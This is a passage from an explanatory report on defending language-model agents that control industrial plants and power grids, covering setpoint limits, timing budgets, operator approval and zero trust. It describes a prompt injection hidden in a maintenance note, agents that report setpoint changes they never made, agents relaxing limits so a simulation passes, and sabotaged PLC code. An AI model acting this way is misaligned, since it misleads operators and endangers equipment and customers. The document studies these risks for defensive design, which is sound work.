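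The cumulative limit caused nine refusals in Joo and Kim's live runs, while the step limit caused one. The cumulative limit also made the agents less useful, because they could warm the chamber by only about 0.5 °C when the permitted range would have allowed about 1 °C. If several agents can change the same setpoint, the limit has to apply to their combined changes. It also must not reset automatically, because an attacker could then use the full allowance every day.

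Some combinations of setpoints are dangerous even if each setpoint stays close to its starting value. A filter can catch the danger, whichever commands caused it, only if it checks the state of the process, such as the tank level, and not just the commands.

Attackers may also change the limits themselves. In 2017, attackers used the TRITON malware against the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, according to a 2022 FBI notice. Bugs in the malware caused several of the system's controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant went into a safe state, as Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* reports. The plant escaped harm largely because the attackers made mistakes, so the case is weak evidence that the controllers can resist tampering.

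The filter's limits should therefore be stored on a device that the agent cannot write to, ideally one with a physical key switch that blocks changes to its program. This includes engineering agents like the one from Siemens, which may be able to edit the filter if they can edit control logic. The plant database and the digital twin that a validator relies on need the same protection, because a false entry in either could let a harmful proposal pass.

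An agent can also wear out equipment without exceeding any limit on the process. If the tank's inlet valve takes 10 s to open and 10 s to close, an agent could put it through 4,320 cycles a day while the level stayed normal. A valve built for 100,000 cycles would last 23 days. A ten-minute wait between movements, similar to the one in Joo and Kim's safety layer, would limit the valve to 72 cycles a day, and it would last almost four years.

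Energy waste is harder to prevent with a fixed rule. An agent that heats and cools the same air stream can keep the temperature exactly right while using several times the normal energy. Operators could compare the plant's energy use with what the old PID controller needed in similar weather and at similar output. This is a form of anomaly detection, with the usual false alarms and delays, but a delay of a few hours would waste only energy.

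## Matching each defence to its place in the control system

A defence that costs almost nothing in one part of a plant can be unusable in another, so designers need a way to choose. In January 2026, Hatami and colleagues proposed a method called SENTINEL, which has six phases:

1. Describe the system: how fast it must respond, what computing power it has, which data and tools the agent trusts, and how much harm a failure could do.
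2. Rank the threats by likelihood, impact, difficulty of detection and cost of defence. Ordinary good security practice is enough for the low-ranking ones.
3. Discard every defence that breaks a hard limit, such as a deadline or the memory of an edge device. Score the rest on accuracy, computing needs, ease of integration, upkeep, privacy and cost.
4. Arrange the chosen defences in layers that block bad inputs, detect what gets through, respond to it and learn from it.
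5. Test the design on a testbed or digital twin, then on a less critical part of the plant, with a quick way to switch each new defence off.
6. Monitor the results, and revise the design when accuracy drops, the plant changes or attackers find new methods.

Defences that are too slow are discarded before scoring because a high score on other criteria cannot make up for a missed deadline. The mains-frequency check, for example, is too slow for a relay, however accurate it is and however little computing power it needs, but it remains a candidate for checking a digital twin.

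Hatami and colleagues argue that SENTINEL is good practice, but they report no trial of it. They rate many defences with words such as "high" and "low", so two designers could rank the same options differently. The measurements in their case study come from ANCHOR-Grid, the mains-frequency check, whose accuracy fell from 99.9 to 95 percent as network delay rose from under 5 ms to 200 ms. The case study, which used no language-model agent, fits this existing design into the six phases. That is weaker evidence for SENTINEL than using the phases to choose a new design.

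### An agent that adjusts voltage every five minutes

Suppose a utility uses a language-model agent that proposes a new voltage setpoint for part of its network every five minutes. Voltage regulators hold the voltage near the setpoint between proposals, and protective relays work independently of the agent. The agent may choose values between 97 and 103 percent of normal voltage and change the setpoint by at most 1 percentage point at a time.

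The table gives each defence an allowance that a timer enforces. The times are illustrative.

| Defence | Time allowance | Location | If it is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | A few milliseconds per message | Network gateway and regulators | The receiver discards the message |
| Anomaly detection | Runs continuously; 1 s to read its latest result | Control-centre server | The agent skips this cycle |
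| Command limits | 10 ms, once before the simulation and again before delivery | Control-centre server, then a PLC that the agent cannot reprogram | The PLC sends nothing |
| Guard model | 5 s per attempt | On-site server with a GPU | The software blocks the proposal |
| Simulation | 10 s per attempt, and 10 s before delivery | Control-centre server | The software rejects the proposal |
| Human approval | 90 s | Control room | The proposal expires |

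In every case, if a result is late, the previous setpoint stays in effect. That is usually harmless for another five minutes, but demand changes over the day, so the regulators could return to a conventional schedule after three missed cycles.

The agent gets 60 s per attempt and at most two attempts. Each attempt also needs 5 s for the guard and 10 s for the simulation. Final delivery takes 1 s and the regulators need 30 s to move, so the worst case is

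1 + 2 · (60 + 5 + 10) + 90 + 10 + 1 + 30 = 282 s

This leaves 18 s to spare, so a third attempt would not fit. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* measures time to verified answer, which is the total time for the model, its tools and the checks over all attempts. Here it is at most 150 s for the two attempts. A time budget based only on this measure would omit the further 120 s needed for the operator and the moving equipment.

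The agent must also stay within its 60 s at the end of a long session. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a language model directed a robot while its conversation history grew. In one run without caching (reusing earlier computation), the median response time rose from 17.6 s in the early turns to 85.0 s in the late ones. The voltage agent can avoid this slowdown by starting each cycle with a short, fresh summary of the grid.

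The defences catch different attacks. Suppose a maintenance note contains a hidden instruction to raise the setpoint from 100 to 110 percent. The guard may miss it, but the command limits will block the resulting command. If the instruction is to raise it to 101 percent instead, the command is within the limits, but the simulation may still reject it. On a sunny day, solar panels could make the voltage at the far end of the line 4.5 percentage points higher than at the regulator, so the far end would reach 105.5 percent, above a 105 percent limit.

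If the attacker also falsifies the solar readings, the simulation will pass the command. The anomaly detector then needs a reading from another source, such as a meter at the far end that reports over a separate network.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, predict another way for a simulation to miss an unsafe command. When no solution satisfies every limit, an agent may relax one to get an answer. If the simulation uses the relaxed limit, it will find nothing wrong. The simulation should therefore take its limits from a file that the agent cannot change. It should also check every step of a sequence, because a grid can pass through an unsafe state on the way to a safe one. These failures are predictions about future systems, since the few existing prototypes act only on simulators.

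Al-Refai and colleagues describe one of those prototypes, Grid-Agent, in which a second agent checks each repair in an isolated copy of the grid and undoes it if it fails. A failed repair in the copy doesn't affect customers, but on the real network they would receive the wrong voltage before the repair was undone.

The readings used for a proposal can be four minutes old by the time the operator approves it, and a line may have failed since then. The allocation therefore includes a final simulation with fresh readings just before delivery.

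### How long does an operator need?

Human approval takes up more of the five-minute cycle than all the automatic checks together. An operator who spends 90 s on each proposal uses 30 percent of every cycle on one agent, so one operator can handle at most three agents. Those agents would have to take turns submitting proposals, because if three arrived at once, the operator would finish the third after 270 s, long after it had expired.

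One agent makes 96 proposals in an eight-hour shift. If nearly all of them are sound, the operator may start approving them without checking closely. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in highly automated plants, where operators who have long been out of the loop suddenly become essential when the automation fails.

Their study had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, respond to faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. For a failed pressure controller, it measured three times from the start of the fault:

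- reaction time, until the operator switches a valve to manual
- response time, until the operator's last adjustment of the valve
- recovery time, until the alarm clears

A quick reaction therefore doesn't mean the plant is safe. In the hardest scenario, which included a flood of alarms, the participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes it took a colleague to repair the cooling system on site.

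Process-safety engineers often count an operator's response to an alarm as protection only if the operator has at least ten minutes. That figure is a design convention, not a measured response time, and operators can take longer. At Buncefield, the tank gauge showed the same level for more than two hours during filling, and nobody stopped the flow.

By that convention, 90 s is far too short for an operator to be the last protection against damage. It is acceptable for the voltage agent only because an unanswered proposal expires and the regulators keep operating.

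The operator also needs trustworthy information. In Joo and Kim's live runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had not made, so the approval screen should show the proposed command and independent readings, not just the agent's summary. An attacker may also imitate a colleague's voice to get approval. Hatami and colleagues suggest confirming risky commands over a separate channel, for example with a QR code that changes each time. To limit the burden on operators, they reserve it for high-privilege commands and cases where a detector has already found something suspicious.

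### When a person can stay in the loop

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, partly because of latency. They also warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. For human oversight to prevent this, approval must take less time than the process can safely wait, and the operator must notice and correct the problem before it does damage (the time-to-harm condition).

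If the first condition holds, a person can approve each command in advance, as with the voltage agent. A mistake can then escalate unnoticed only if the operator has approved it.

Sometimes only the second condition holds. Suppose a cloud passes over a solar farm and a battery has to respond within 20 s to keep the voltage within limits. An operator who needs 90 s to approve the command would be too slow. But if a wrong command would take 30 minutes to overheat a transformer, the operator probably has time to notice an alarm and reverse the command. A small learned controller could then act alone within fixed limits while the operator supervises.

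If a wrong command could do damage within seconds, waiting for a person's approval would make every response too late, but a mistake by an agent acting alone could escalate before anyone noticed. A relay or another fixed controller has to handle such cases, using settings that a person has approved beforehand.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that operators can approve every decision, even when they have minutes to do so. They argue that an operator cannot digest a complete new generation schedule and act on it every 15 minutes, and suggest that people check selected stages of the scheduling instead. For automatic voltage control, they propose that people set an "envelope" of permitted behaviour and step in only when the system leaves it.

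They did not measure how long operators take to review a proposal, and a single voltage setpoint is much easier to review than a whole schedule. But an envelope would help an operator who oversees several agents. If 5 percent of one agent's proposals fell outside it, the operator would review about 14 a day instead of 288. The other 274 would pass without human review, so the envelope must also limit the total change over a day.

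### Doing the slow work in advance

A slow check causes no delay if it finishes before the system needs the answer. *GridPilot* (2026) applies this to an AI data centre that has promised to cut its power use when the grid frequency drops. A small real-time program looks up a new power limit for each processor in an existing table. It finds the limit within 1 ms and has set it on every processor after 6 ms. Across 90 trials, the processors took a median of 97 ms to complete 95 percent of the change in power. Slower software then has the next hour to plan.

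*Agentic RDZ* (2026) describes the same division in a system that protects radio receivers from interference. In ten trials, the agent took a median of 73.74 s to detect a problem, decide what to do, act and verify the result. A protective action prepared in advance took 0.14 ms to compute.

The voltage agent could prepare its setpoints overnight. With 5 levels of demand, 4 levels of sunshine and 10 possible line failures, it would need 200 setpoints, which would take about 33 minutes to simulate at 10 s each. An operator could review the table in the morning, and a PLC could look up the right setpoint whenever conditions changed. But the table grows quickly. Including another piece of equipment with 10 possible positions would require 2,000 setpoints and about five and a half hours of simulation. The PLC also needs a fallback for conditions that aren't in the table.

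An agent can also write the PLC's control program. Once engineers have tested and installed the program, the PLC runs it in every scan without calling a model. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests such programs in simulated factories. After each PLC scan, the simulator moves the equipment according to the program's commands and sends back new sensor readings. This can reveal mistakes that are hard to see in the code. For example, a program may close a gripper, wait for a fixed time and then raise the lift. If the gripper is slower than expected, the lift leaves the workpiece behind.

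The benchmark has 100 tasks, which the simulator runs under different operating conditions, giving 473 combinations of task and conditions. Easy tasks involve one function, medium tasks combine several functions of one job, and hard tasks have independent jobs that share equipment. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, which had to write each program in one attempt, without tools or feedback.

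| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 84% | 84% | 25% |
| Broke a safety rule, motion control | 2% | 7% | 65% |
| Broke a safety rule, material handling | 0% | 2% | 32% |

A program can complete its task and still break a safety rule, so testers need to measure both. When GPT-5.5's program passed a preliminary check of its format and its input and output connections, it still failed the task or broke a safety rule in 37 percent of cases.

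Four published workflows that generate and then verify code did no better overall. Using GPT-5.5, they scored 41 to 49 percent on the same measure, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.5 alone in a matched test. In one case, the program passed safety checks that the workflow had also generated, because both contained the same mistake. They required confirmation that a receiver had the workpiece before the gripper let go, but the receiver could not confirm this until the gripper had let go. A person or tool other than the program's author should therefore write the tests.

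Newer models may write better programs. Kim and colleagues did not compare their simulator with measurements from physical equipment, and the simulator leaves out contact forces, so a program that passes in simulation still needs tests on the real machine.

Testing in advance allows far more checks than a five-minute cycle does. If a program passes n independent, randomly chosen tests without breaking a rule, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they need 3,000 clean tests, which would take 50 hours on one computer at one minute per test.

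Even 3,000 tests without a failure are weak evidence against deliberate sabotage. An attacker who manipulated the agent could have it write a program that works correctly until a certain date. Random tests would probably miss this, so an engineer also has to read the code.

### Is timing an excuse?

Critics can reasonably object that the industry overstates its timing problem. In the voltage example, the automatic checks together take about 42 s of the 300 s, even with two attempts. *AIR* (2026), which presents a system for detecting and handling incidents caused by agents, also found that checking for an incident took only a small fraction of the agent's working time, but repairing the damage usually took about as long as the agent's own work.

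Hatami and colleagues sometimes overstate the problem too. In their table of attacks on the link between users and agents, they require prompt-injection detection within milliseconds. Detection that fast would be necessary if a language model were part of a millisecond control loop, but current models are too slow for such loops. For the voltage agent, the first phase of their own method would give a limit of several seconds.

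Recent attacks support the objection. Attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, and *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the affected devices should not have been on the internet. Many had default passwords or none, and were not separated from other parts of the network. Fixing these weaknesses adds no delay to a control loop, except for a small delay from some firewalls. Passwords, for example, are checked at login, not in every PLC scan.

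An owner who rejects a defence because of timing should be able to name the deadline it would cause the system to miss and give the defence's measured worst-case execution time. But a defence can fit the deadline and still be unsuitable, for example because it needs a restart or because a 20-year-old controller cannot run it.

### Zero trust in a control system

Zero trust is an approach to IT security that assumes an intruder may already be inside the network, so it checks each request instead of granting access to users or devices merely because they are on the network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published in April with four other US departments and agencies, explains how to use the approach in OT. It keeps many IT methods but rejects a blanket transfer.

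| IT control | Use in OT | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the network into zones | Advised | Use firewalls or one-way links, and let each zone run by itself |
| Secure remote access | Advised | Use one well-protected entry point that requires a second proof of identity |
| Protecting messages | Adapted | Put signing before encryption; encrypt data that enter or leave the control network |
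| Finding devices on the network | Adapted | Mostly listen to existing traffic |
| Installing patches | Adapted | Use planned maintenance windows, but patch remote-access systems more often |
| Restricting accounts | Adapted | Keep audited emergency accounts for operators |
| Security software on each computer | Adapted | Test compatibility first, and deliver updates through an intermediate server |
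| Routine active scanning | Discouraged for old devices | A scan may knock a device offline |
| Connected IT and OT login systems | Ruled out | Keep the two systems separate |

Latency is a reason for only a few of these changes, mainly the caution about encryption. Most of the others protect old equipment or keep the process running, which supports the view that timing is often not the main obstacle.

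CISA and its partners note an advantage of signing: an expired certificate will not halt operations if the messages remain readable. However, this works only if devices fail open, accepting messages whose signatures they can no longer verify, which brings back the risk of forged commands.

The one-way links, called data diodes, suit an agent that only gives advice. The agent can receive data from the plant, but a hijacker has no network path for sending commands back. The voltage agent has to send setpoints, so it needs a restricted path back to the plant. The gateway on that path could accept only the value that the operator approved, and only once. Someone who stole the agent's password could then neither repeat an old command nor send a new one.

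The guide also recommends requiring a second proof of identity for changes to the firmware or control logic of critical systems, and having engineering, safety and operations staff review each change. These steps can take days, but they happen before the program runs. PLC code written by an agent should go through the same process, and the agent should not have permission to install it. The agent should also have no access to the operators' emergency accounts, which must work when the normal access checks fail.
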